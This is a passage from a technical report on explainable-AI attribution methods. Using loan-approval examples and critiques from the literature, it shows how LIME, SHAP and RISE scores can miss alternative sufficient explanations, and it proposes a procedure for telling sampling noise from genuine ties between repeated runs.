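Listing every explanation requires access to the model's rules or weights and can take hours. LIME, SHAP and RISE need only the model's outputs, and they return one number per feature no matter how many explanations the prediction has. Since we know the loan's complete set of explanations, we can calculate the scores each method would reach with unlimited sampling and check how much of the set a reader could recover from them.

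### What each method samples

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE all explain the prediction itself, so they differ only in how they remove features and summarise influence. As before, g(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are visible.

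LIME works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets S of features to keep.
2. Fill in the other features, with fixed values for images or random replacement values for tables, and run the model to get g(S).
3. Give each sample a weight w(S), which is larger the closer the altered input is to the original.
4. Find the intercept b and the coefficients aᵢ that minimise the sum, over all samples, of

w(S) × [ g(S) − b − (sum of aᵢ over the features i in S) ]².

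The coefficient aᵢ is the score of feature i. If all samples have equal weight and each feature stays visible half the time, it converges to

aᵢ = (average of g(S) over subsets with i) − (average of g(S) over subsets without i).

Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. LIME's usual weights favour samples with few features hidden, so its actual coefficients are somewhat different.

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear model. It fills in hidden features with values from background data, ignoring any relationship with the features that stay fixed, and averages the outputs. Its weight for a subset of s features is

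w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ].

With four features, each single feature and each set of three gets a weight of 1/4, and each pair gets 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear model has to match g exactly at both. If the fit includes every subset, the coefficients are the Shapley values:

φᵢ = the sum, over all T without i, of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T) ].

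Permutation sampling estimates the same quantity without a regression. It puts the features in a random order, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the output changes when each one appears. The average change for feature i over many orders approaches φᵢ.

RISE sets the hidden pixels to zero and gives each pixel the average output over the samples in which it was visible:

rᵢ = average of g(S) over subsets with i.

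RISE doesn't subtract the average for samples without the pixel. A pixel with no effect therefore gets the overall average instead of zero.

### The loan's scores

When the baseline is the 18-year-old who fails every other condition, the model approves exactly when S is sufficient under the strictest test, so g(S) = v(S).

In any order of the four features, exactly one feature turns the refusal into an approval. Age does this only if purpose comes first and age second, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 1/12. Purpose has the same value by the same reasoning. Credit and bank share the other 20 orders equally, so each gets 10/24, or 5/12.

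Suppose RISE keeps each feature visible half the time. Every subset that contains credit or bank leads to approval, so both features score 1. Of the eight subsets that contain age, only {age} leads to a refusal, so age scores 7/8. Purpose scores the same.

| Score | Age | Purpose | Credit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
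| RISE | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows correctly show that every feature matters, and that credit and bank matter more than age and purpose. An exact RISE score of 1 also shows that a feature is sufficient on its own, because the average includes the sample in which only that feature is visible. But a run with many features will almost never draw that sample.

The table doesn't show that age and purpose work as a pair. A reader could just as well suppose that age goes with credit and purpose with bank. The Shapley values also don't show that credit alone is sufficient.

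The scores also depend on what replaces the hidden features. In the earlier population with independent features, 95% of applicants are over 20 and 10% are borrowing for education. With these applicants as background data, g(S) is the probability of approval given the features in S, and the Shapley values become 0.003 for age, 0.162 for purpose, and 0.171 each for credit and bank. Purpose now looks almost as important as credit, and age looks negligible. Most people in the background data are over 20, so the age condition that purpose depends on is nearly always met even when age is hidden, and revealing age adds little to g.

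Shapley values sometimes distinguish models that other scores cannot. For example, the two loan rules with identical Deegan-Packel scores have different Shapley values. For the second rule, whose minimal subsets are {bank}, {credit, age} and {credit, purpose}, the Shapley values are 1/12 each for age and purpose, 1/4 for credit and 7/12 for bank.

### Either feature, or both

The simplest ambiguous case has two features. Suppose one model approves an applicant if either feature 1 or feature 2 meets its condition, and another approves only if both do. If an applicant meets both conditions, both models approve, but the first approval has two minimal sufficient subsets, {1} and {2}, while the second has one, {1, 2}.

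| Visible features | Output if either suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first feature in an ordering gets all the credit in the "either" model, and the last gets it all in the "both" model. Each feature comes first in half the orderings and last in the other half, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both models. An unweighted linear fit also gives each feature a slope of 1/2 in both models.

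The loan example also has such a counterpart: a much stricter lender who approves only if the credit score is above 700, the balance is above 50,000, and the applicant is either over 20 or borrowing for education. Our applicant still qualifies, with the same Shapley values of 1/12, 1/12, 5/12 and 5/12. But the credit score is no longer sufficient alone, and this lender would refuse the applicant if it dropped to 650.

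The stricter rule's abductive explanations are {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}, which are the original rule's contrastive subsets. Swapping the two kinds of subset never changes the Shapley values. A feature that completes the approval in some order under one rule also completes it in the reverse order under the other. Shapley values weight all orders equally when averaging, so they are the same for both rules.

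Some scores do reflect the difference. The intercept of the unweighted fit is 1/4 in the "either" model and −1/4 in the "both" model, but LIME users normally look only at the coefficients. LIME can also distinguish the two models when it uses its usual weights, because hiding one feature changes nothing in the "either" model but flips the decision in the "both" model. RISE gives both features a score of 1 in the "either" model and 1/2 in the "both" model. Its scores for the stricter lender are 1/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, well below those for the original loan. But if we rescale each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, as people often do to display a heatmap, both sets become 0, 0, 1 and 1.

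### The symmetry argument

Another pair of models defeats all of these methods, even with the intercept and the unscaled scores. Number four features of an application: (1) a steady job, (2) savings, (3) a guarantor and (4) property. One lender approves if

(1 and 2) or (3 and 4),

and another approves if

(1 and 3) or (2 and 4).

The applicant has a job, savings, a guarantor and property, and the baseline has none of these. If the applicant lost the guarantor and the property, the first lender would still approve, because a job and savings are enough, but the second would refuse.

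A score treats features symmetrically if renaming the features only renames the scores. Under the first rule, any such score must be equal for job and savings, because swapping them leaves the rule unchanged. The guarantor and the property must have equal scores for the same reason. Swapping the two pairs also leaves the rule unchanged, so all four features must have the same score. The second rule is the first with the names "savings" and "guarantor" exchanged, so all four features have that same score under it too.

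The Shapley values are therefore 1/4 for every feature under both rules. The unweighted slopes are all 3/8, and the RISE scores are all 5/8. LIME's weights don't distinguish the rules if they depend only on how many features are hidden. The argument also covers scores calculated from a complete list of explanations, such as the Deegan-Packel index, which gives every feature 1/2 under both rules.

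In practice, sampling can break the symmetry, for instance if savings are more common than guarantors in the background data, or if RISE tends to hide neighbouring pixels together. The scores under the two rules could then differ, but a reader would need to know how the sampling was done to tell which differences came from the model.

More samples bring the estimates closer to the exact scores, but even an exact score doesn't show whether a feature suffices alone. In the loan example, permutation sampling estimates credit's score of 5/12 with a standard error of about 0.016 from 1,000 random orders and about 0.005 from 10,000. This ambiguity is a separate problem from scores that change between runs, since a stable score can have it too.

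### Scoring pairs of features

The missing information is about combinations, so one remedy is to score pairs as well. The Shapley interaction index for features i and j compares the effect of adding both with the sum of their separate effects:

Iᵢⱼ is the sum, over all sets T containing neither i nor j, of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ g(T ∪ {i, j}) − g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T ∪ {j}) + g(T) ].

A positive index means that the features tend to be needed together, and a negative index means that one tends to make the other redundant. For two features, the index is +1 if both are needed and −1 if either suffices.

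For the first of the two lenders with symmetric rules, take the pair of job and savings. With neither the guarantor nor the property visible, adding both features produces an approval that neither produces alone, so the bracket equals 1. It is also 1 when only the guarantor or only the property is visible. When both are visible, the approval is already secure and the bracket is 0. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

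I₁₂ = 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 0 = 2/3.

For job and guarantor, the bracket is 0 except when savings and property are both visible. In that case, adding either job or guarantor completes a pair and makes the other redundant, so the bracket is −1 and I₁₃ = −1/3. The two values are swapped for the second lender, so the index distinguishes the models.

It also recovers the structure of the original loan. Age and purpose have an interaction of +1/3, credit and bank have −2/3, and every other pair has −1/6. Grouping features that interact positively gives {age, purpose}, {credit} and {bank}, which is the correct explanation set.

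This grouping can fail, as it does for the earlier lender who wants any two of a steady job, savings and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, every pair is a minimal sufficient subset, yet every pairwise interaction is zero. A job and savings are both required when the guarantor is missing, but either one is enough when the guarantor is present, and these two effects cancel. The pairwise interactions would also be zero in a model that gave a third of a point for each feature. Telling the two models apart requires the three-way interaction, which is −2 for the lender and 0 for the points model.

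Exact interactions, like exact Shapley values, require the output for all 2ⁿ subsets. Researchers therefore estimate them from samples, and Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, analyse how quickly the error grows. For one common estimator, which reuses every sample for every interaction, they show that the variance with m samples is at most proportional to

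- (log n)/m for single features,
- nᵏ⁻¹/m for interactions among k features, where k is at least 2.

If the number of features rises from 20 to 200, the bound grows tenfold for pairs and a hundredfold for triples.

Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, samples subsets, trains boosted trees to predict g(S) from S, and calculates the interactions in the trees exactly. On 54 datasets, it was more accurate than the best earlier estimators with both small and large samples. In one example, explaining how an image and a caption match took 2,048 model calls. Tests on CLIP, another model that compares images with text, used between 1,000 and 100,000 calls for inputs of about 60 to 72 parts. The method can handle more than 1,000 features, which have about half a million pairs.

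However, these interactions describe the trees, which only approximate the model. For example, if two features never appear on the same path through a tree, their estimated interaction is zero. ProxySHAP can use the same samples to estimate what the trees missed, but Thies and colleagues recommend this correction mainly for fewer than 30 features or when m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. On CLIP, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

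Interactions can also help estimate ordinary Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) presents a method that includes selected interactions in its regression. In tests with 10,000 samples, it had much lower error than a similar method without them. At one second per model call, that many samples would take nearly three hours if run one after another. The method still gives only one Shapley value per feature, so it cannot distinguish between the two lenders with symmetric rules.

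### Two correct answers for one prediction

In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) argue that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets can both be correct yet differ on which features mattered. One of their models scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

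The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets a score of 0.7. The only minimal subset that preserves it is {nice}, since the model never checks for "good" once it finds "nice". But the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would have raised the score to 0.6 if "nice" had been missing.

The model gives a second review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", a score of 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is {very, good}. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice", which is outside the subset, has about three times the value of "very", which is in it. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu calls the minimal sufficient subset a pointwise explanation. She calls the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation because they average over altered versions of the input.

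Advocates of Shapley values have appealed to human intuition. According to Camburu and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide a payment that depended on the highest of three scores (5, 4 and 0). All the participants chose 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee did not report how many people took part or what instructions they received. How to divide money fairly is also a different question from which features were enough to produce a prediction.

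Another example is a model that scores only taste, applied to the beer review "Tastes good, refreshing". Adding either "good" or "refreshing" to "Tastes" gives a score of 0.6, so the minimal sufficient subsets are {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each of the other words. Camburu and colleagues note that these values don't show whether the model needs both "good" and "refreshing" or just one of them. A different model, which gives 0.3 to any review that mentions taste and 0.6 only if both words are also present, has the same Shapley values.

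Neither form of explanation is reliable when hiding a word changes how the model processes the rest. A third model scores only smell, and it links each opinion word to the nearest visible word for an aspect of the beer. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it correctly links "peculiar" to the smell. Hiding "Tastes" makes it link "horrible" to the smell as well. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", even though the model doesn't score taste. The minimal sufficient subset, {peculiar, smell}, is more informative here.

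In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the minimal sufficient subsets are misleading. The model that scores taste has two of them, each containing "Tastes" and one occurrence of "amazing". But the second "amazing" describes the smell, and the model links it to taste only when other words are hidden. The Shapley values make this clearer, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

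Camburu and colleagues therefore suggest using both forms. For the first film review, the subset shows that "nice" was enough, and the Shapley values show that "good" would have mattered if "nice" had been absent.

### Credit for features in no explanation

Averaging can also give a nonzero score to a feature that belongs to no abductive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call such features irrelevant and all others relevant. In one of their examples, a model with three binary features returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0.

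For the input (1, 0, 1), the model returns x₂, which is 0. The only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, because once x₁ and x₂ are fixed, x₃ has no effect. Under SHAP's definition, g(S) is the average output over all values of the hidden features, and here every input is equally likely. Feature 3 gets a Shapley value of 1/8 because knowing x₃ changes the expected output when x₁ is hidden.

A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so feature 1 is relevant. Its Shapley value is zero because revealing x₁ raises the average output in some orders and lowers it by the same amount in others.

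Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four binary features, with all 16 inputs to each. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for at least one input, and in 11.90% a relevant feature scored zero.

These percentages count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for about 10% of all inputs. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables that nobody would train, but the problem also occurs in trained models. For decision trees trained on six small datasets, the share of inputs with such a misranking ranged from 3% to 59%.

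One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. In Camburu's terms, a Shapley value describes the neighbourhood of an input, where x₁ may be 0 and x₃ does matter. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a claim from earlier work that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. But Shapley's theory guarantees a feature zero only if revealing it never changes g, and revealing x₃ does change the average. The calculation therefore follows Shapley's rules, but a score of 1/8 is not evidence that x₃ helped produce this output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) also traces the misleading scores to the average, and suggests leaving some sets of features out of it.

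Some of the later counterexamples are weaker. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), also by Huang and Marques-Silva, considers models with more than two classes and averages the class numbers. In one example, the model returns class 3 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns class 4 if x₂ = 1 and class 0 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), the relevant feature x₁ scores 0 and the irrelevant x₂ scores 1/2. If the classes are only names, their numbers are arbitrary, yet renumbering classes 3, 4 and 0 as 0, 1 and 2 changes the scores to −5/8 for x₁ and −1/8 for x₂. If we instead explain whether the model returns the predicted class, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, x₂ correctly scores 0. This objection doesn't apply to the three-feature example above, because its output is already 0 or 1.

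Models that predict quantities provide better evidence because their outputs are real numbers. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) gives a two-feature example where the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/4. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe similar failures in models whose output changes smoothly. They argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Reassessment is reasonable for conclusions about which features were enough for a prediction, but less so for conclusions about how features affect the average output.

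### Corrected scores

The critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the average output with v(S) under the strictest test. A feature then scores zero exactly when it belongs to no abductive explanation, and the numbering of the classes does not affect the scores. The loan's values of 1/12, 1/12, 5/12 and 5/12 are these corrected scores.

A score guaranteed to be zero only for irrelevant features is hard to compute in general, because it would reveal which features are relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers.

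nuSHAP, a tool from Létoffé and colleagues, estimates the corrected scores by permutation sampling. For complex models, it replaces the strictest test with the earlier check against recorded cases, applied to a sample of inputs. This check is fast but can miss a counterexample outside the sample.

The nuSHAP paper compares nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, scoring agreement from 0, when the two top-five lists share no features, to 1, when they match in order. It concludes that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods, but its average scores are more mixed, at 0.84 for the iris flower data, 0.70 and 0.53 for two other small datasets, and between 0.05 and 0.41 for the remaining tables. The digits scored 0.0, but two methods can easily select different top fives from hundreds of pixels. The comparison shows that the choice between average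 output and sufficiency often changes the ranking, but not which ranking is more useful.

Biradar and colleagues compute scores from the list of abductive explanations, and these also give irrelevant features zero. Besides the Deegan-Packel index, they propose the Holler-Packel index, which counts how many explanations contain a feature, and a responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation containing it. For the loan, the Holler-Packel index is 1 for every feature, so age and credit look the same. The responsibility index is 1/2 for age and purpose and 1 for credit and bank, so it shows which features suffice alone. Both indices give the same scores for the lender who accepts a job with savings and the lender who accepts a job with a guarantor, even though the indices are computed from the complete set of explanations.

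## Telling noise from real alternatives when repeated runs disagree

In practice, attribution scores for a large model are always estimates, so a second run may give different scores. To tell whether the difference reflects real alternative explanations or noise, the analyst first needs to know what changed between the runs.

### Three reasons why runs differ

The simplest reason repeated runs disagree is that they use too few samples. LIME draws new samples on every call unless the user sets a random seed, as *Green LIME* (2025) notes. Setting the seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. SHAP has the same problem when there are too many subsets or orders of features to try them all and it has to sample them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

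SHAP also needs background data, and drawing new background rows for each run changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose we draw 20 rows from the earlier population, in which 95% of applicants are over 20. About 36% of such draws contain nobody aged 20 or under. With one of those backgrounds, the loan applicant's purpose guarantees approval, so purpose gets the same Shapley value as the credit score and the balance, and age gets zero. If the background includes even one younger applicant who fails the credit and balance conditions, purpose gets a lower value than the other two and age gets a positive one. Both results can be exact, because the first describes a population of over-20s and the second describes one that includes younger people.

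*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) computed 100 SHAP rankings with backgrounds of 100 rows and another 100 with backgrounds of 1,000 rows. The rankings fluctuated less with the larger backgrounds. Features in the middle of the ranking moved more than those at the top and bottom.

The third reason is that someone retrained the model between the runs, so the two explanations describe different functions. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP on a fixed model did on two small datasets, but less on two large ones.

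### Instability in LIME

Much of the early work on run-to-run variation was about LIME. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, created artificial data with known important features. A decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and within each group only three of the eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the top three features each time.

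In several groups, LIME mostly picked the features that the tree had used to divide the cases and missed the ones that determined the label within the group. A feature can therefore appear in many runs and still be wrong. For one group, Zhang and colleagues recovered the right features by drawing the altered copies from a region a tenth as wide. However, they knew the rule behind the data, not the rule the forest had learned, so LIME was partly right if the forest itself relied on the dividing features.

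Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of agreement between runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average proportion of selected features that two runs share. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap. Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on an applicant in an Italian loan dataset whom a boosted tree model had classified as a good payer. They varied the penalty on large coefficients and the kernel width, which controls how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance. The ten explanations agreed when these settings were well chosen but were completely different when they were badly chosen.

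Visani and colleagues warn that agreement between runs doesn't show that an explanation closely matches the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* applied their stability index to LIME, SHAP and a causal method, and reported poor stability for LIME.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tried to choose the number of samples automatically. LIME often selects features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with the part of the output that the linear model does not yet explain. S-LIME tests whether the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is statistically significant. If it is not, S-LIME estimates how many samples would be needed, draws them and starts again.

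For a tumour classified by a random forest, LIME with 1,000 samples selected only three features consistently in 100 runs. Zhou and colleagues also scored the overlap between the features selected in 20 runs, with 1 meaning the lists match and 0 meaning they share nothing. For the first feature alone, LIME scored 0.61 and S-LIME scored 1. The difference was larger for a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 times). On two patients, LIME scored between 0.17 and 0.37, and S-LIME between 0.78 and 1.

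S-LIME needs an upper limit on the number of samples because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, two features may be equally important near the input, and no number of samples will separate them. In the tumour example, the fifth feature still varied at the limit of 10,000 samples because two candidates had very similar effects.

Other variants change how LIME samples. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many of them, including one for text that uses attention weights to narrow the search. DLIME avoids random sampling by using only existing training cases. Visani and colleagues point out that DLIME may approximate the model badly in regions with few training cases, so its explanations can be perfectly stable but inaccurate.

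Ordinary LIME can also be fairly stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran it ten times on each of 100 images, always with the same patches. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten patches averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Five SHAP runs on one model

Hwang and colleagues studied SHAP in much more detail, using four tabular datasets and five kinds of model, from single decision trees to neural networks. In the main experiments, they explained each test case five times and compared all ten pairs of runs. Each run used 100 background rows, a sample size common in SHAP's official tutorials.

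For each pair of runs, Hwang and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores, the overlap between the top three features, and the similarity of the full rankings, with more weight on the top. To judge whether a difference was large, they used two reference models of random disagreement. The model for distances divides a total score of 0.4 among the features at random and tends to give most of it to a few. The model for rankings randomly reorders one shared ranking, with small changes more likely than large ones. Each model gives a range of values, and the researchers counted the pairs of runs that differed by more than the lowest value in that range.

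The table shows results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, using Kernel SHAP with randomly drawn background rows. The last two columns give the share of run pairs that differed.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Top-three set differed | Leading feature differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
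| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the larger of the two credit datasets, two SHAP runs ranked different features first almost half the time. Yet on this dataset and the others, the distance between runs exceeded the reference value in 0% of pairs, after rounding, so anyone who checked only the distance would have concluded that SHAP was stable.

The distance test is very lenient, though. With Hwang and colleagues' settings, the lowest reference value for Give Me Some Credit works out to about 0.125. When they compared individual runs with a run that used all the training data as background, the average distance was 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in this dataset fell seriously behind on payments, so most predicted probabilities are presumably low, which leaves little total score to redistribute.

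The test for the top three features is so strict that replacing even one feature exceeds the reference value. The percentages in the table are therefore just how often the set changed, and neither they nor the 42.9% figure depends on a reference model.

On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs disagreed only because they used different background rows. The dataset's ten features have 1,024 subsets, and Kernel SHAP's budget was large enough to evaluate them all. Each run therefore gave the Shapley values for its own 100 rows, and the top-ranked feature often differed between runs.

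The runs disagreed more for some applicants than for others. All five runs ranked the same feature first for about 32% of the applicants. If every applicant had two features exactly tied for first, all five would agree for only about 6% of them.

Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with backgrounds of different sizes. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. Exact ties would have kept changing the top three at about the same rate, so much of the disagreement at 100 rows was probably noise. On Diabetes, the share fell to about zero when the background was the entire training set, which was inevitable because every run then performed the same calculation.

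On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of run pairs for the two kinds of neural network still differed when every run used all 790 training rows. The remaining disagreement presumably came from sampling, since Kernel SHAP sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of the dataset's 16 features.

The Compress Then Explain method selects background rows that together resemble the full dataset. It reduced leader changes on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%, but slightly increased them on German Credit and Diabetes. K-Means clustering, which replaces the data with 100 representative points that need not be real cases, made the runs agree much more closely.

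However, the K-Means results often differed from those with the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, but in only 6% with randomly drawn rows. Hwang and colleagues note that a compressed background defines a different Shapley value, so the difference isn't necessarily an error. But a lender who chose K-Means for its stability would usually report different features from those it would get with its full training data.

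Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, than for confident ones, with probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the reverse was true for several models. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when all the scores are small, the gaps between them may be small too, so a slight change can reorder them.

The refused applicant in their opening example is an extreme case. The model gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk, yet no two runs had the same top three features, and no feature was in the top three in four or more of the five runs. The number of existing loans ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. For the median German Credit applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four runs.

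Hwang and colleagues describe the differing outputs as "internally valid" explanations. They compare the runs with each other, with the reference models and with full-data runs, but they never hold a run's top features fixed to check whether the prediction stays the same. So "internally valid" can only mean that each run carried out SHAP's calculation.

Checking would have taken little computation. At these settings, one explanation can take 102,400 model evaluations (1,024 subsets, each combined with 100 background rows), while testing one subset against the same rows takes 100. On Give Me Some Credit, each run had already evaluated every subset, so its outputs were enough to list every minimal sufficient subset for that background.

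### How a tie behaves

The loan example has a true tie, so we can calculate what repeated runs would look like. Every run uses the same baseline applicant, who is 18 and fails every other condition, and applies permutation sampling with 100 random orders. The expected scores are the Shapley values calculated earlier, 5/12 each for credit and bank and 1/12 each for age and purpose.

To follow the gap between credit and bank, count +1 when credit completes the approval, −1 when bank does, and 0 otherwise. The average is zero and the variance is 10/12, so after m orders the gap has a standard deviation of

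√(10/12) / √m.

For m = 100, this is 0.09. More orders shrink the gap, but its sign remains a coin toss.

| Random orders per run | Standard deviation of the gap | Typical distance between two runs' scores | Chance that two runs have different leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.113 | about half |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.011 | about half |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | about half |

With a large budget, the loan example reproduces the pattern Hwang and colleagues found, in which the distance barely changes but the leader changes often. The two leaders here are real alternatives, since {credit} and {bank} are each sufficient.

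Repeated runs disagree in the same way when the features are not alternatives. The stricter lender described earlier requires a good credit score, a good balance, and either age or purpose. Reversing each feature order turns one lender's scores into the other's, and every order is as likely as its reverse, so repeated runs have exactly the same distribution of scores for both lenders. No statistic calculated from those scores can tell the lenders apart, however many runs we collect.

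The third explanation, {age, purpose}, would form the top two in fewer than one run in a trillion. Age trails credit by 1/3 on average, more than five times the gap's standard deviation of 0.062 with 100 orders. More samples would make an {age, purpose} result even rarer.

Stable rankings don't rule out alternatives either. Under the earlier rule, the approval has three explanations, {bank}, {credit, age} and {credit, purpose}, but the balance has such a large lead in Shapley value that almost every run of 100 orders would rank it first.

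### Tests for unstable rankings

Statistical tests can show whether a ranking is likely to stay the same with more sampling. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use the estimated scores and their variances to verify the top ranks at a chosen error rate. They ran SHAP repeatedly on 30 German Credit applicants. At an error rate of 5%, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants.

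They also estimate how many samples would separate two features:

n = (z / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²).

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of a single sample for each feature, and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed, and for an exact tie the formula gives no finite number. With the loan's variances, a gap of 0.01 between credit and bank would take about 19,000 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.001 would take 1.9 million.

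Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms keep sampling until they verify the ranking or exhaust the budget. If the budget runs out first, they return "Failed to verify", which could mean an exact tie or a gap too small to detect within the budget. The algorithms can also verify the top features as a set, ignoring their order. For the loan, this would soon confirm that credit and bank are the top two, which is more useful than continuing to sample to find out which ranks first.

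Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run each method 50 times and measure how separate the score distributions of two features are, from 0 when they coincide to 1 when they do not overlap. They show that this measure approaches 0 as the gap between the two features' true scores vanishes. For credit and bank it would be 0 with any number of samples, apart from estimation error.

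On two of Conti and colleagues' four datasets, SHAP scored 1 throughout because its values were practically identical in every run. They kept the background data the same, whereas Hwang and colleagues deliberately varied it. This difference is a good reason to fix the background data before looking for other causes of disagreement between runs.

### A procedure for checking disagreement

None of these studies gives a complete method for separating noise from real alternatives. This report's procedure combines their methods with the definition of a sufficient subset, and none of the studies has tested it as a whole.

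1. **Fix the model and the background.** Save the background rows themselves, because a random seed may not control every part of the software. If the disagreement disappears, the changing background was responsible, and the analyst has to decide which population the question is about.
2. **Raise the budget and watch the values.** Go from 100 samples to 10,000, for example, and run the method several times at each setting. If the gap between two features settles clearly above zero, the earlier changes of leader were noise. If it keeps shrinking towards zero while the leader keeps changing, the features are tied or nearly tied.
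3. **Test each run's top features for sufficiency.** Keep features in order of score until the prediction survives under a stated test, then try to remove each one. If two runs lead to different minimal subsets, these are real alternatives under that test.
4. **Repeat the procedure on a control model.** Write a simple rule that has only one explanation for the same input, and use the same settings. If the procedure reports a second explanation, something is wrong with the procedure.

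The removals in step 3 matter because a list can be sufficient just by being long. For the loan, every pair of features is sufficient, so any top-two list would pass. The test also has to suit the claim. Checking against 100 background rows takes little compute, but a guarantee for every possible applicant requires a solver. With looser tests, a subset that passes the removal check may still contain a smaller sufficient one.

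A suitable control for the loan example is a rule that approves only if the credit score exceeds 700 and the bank balance exceeds 50,000. Its only explanation is {credit, bank}. Both features have a Shapley value of 1/2, so the top-ranked feature still changes in about half of reruns. The table shows the procedure applied to all three rules, again with the 18-year-old baseline.

| Rule | Standard deviation of the credit–bank gap, from 100 to 10,000 orders | Minimal subsets found in step 3 |
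|---|---|---|
| Original loan | 0.091 to 0.009 | {credit}, {bank} |
| Stricter lender | 0.091 to 0.009 | {age, credit, bank}, {purpose, credit, bank} |
| Control | 0.100 to 0.010 | {credit, bank} |

The first two steps give much the same result for all three rules, and only the sufficiency test separates them. For the stricter lender, the order of credit and bank does not matter because both are necessary. Age and purpose are tied for third place, but each completes a different explanation. A change further down the list can therefore reveal a real alternative even when a change at the top is meaningless.

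Zhou and colleagues had a good control because they ran LIME and S-LIME on a formula with five inputs whose local effects they could calculate. Two of the inputs had nearly equal effects (5.2 and 5), and LIME sometimes selected these two in a different order, while S-LIME was consistent. Zhang and colleagues' artificial data is less suitable as a control because they explained a model trained on the data and could not be sure what the model had learned.

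### Rerunning LIME or SHAP to collect alternatives

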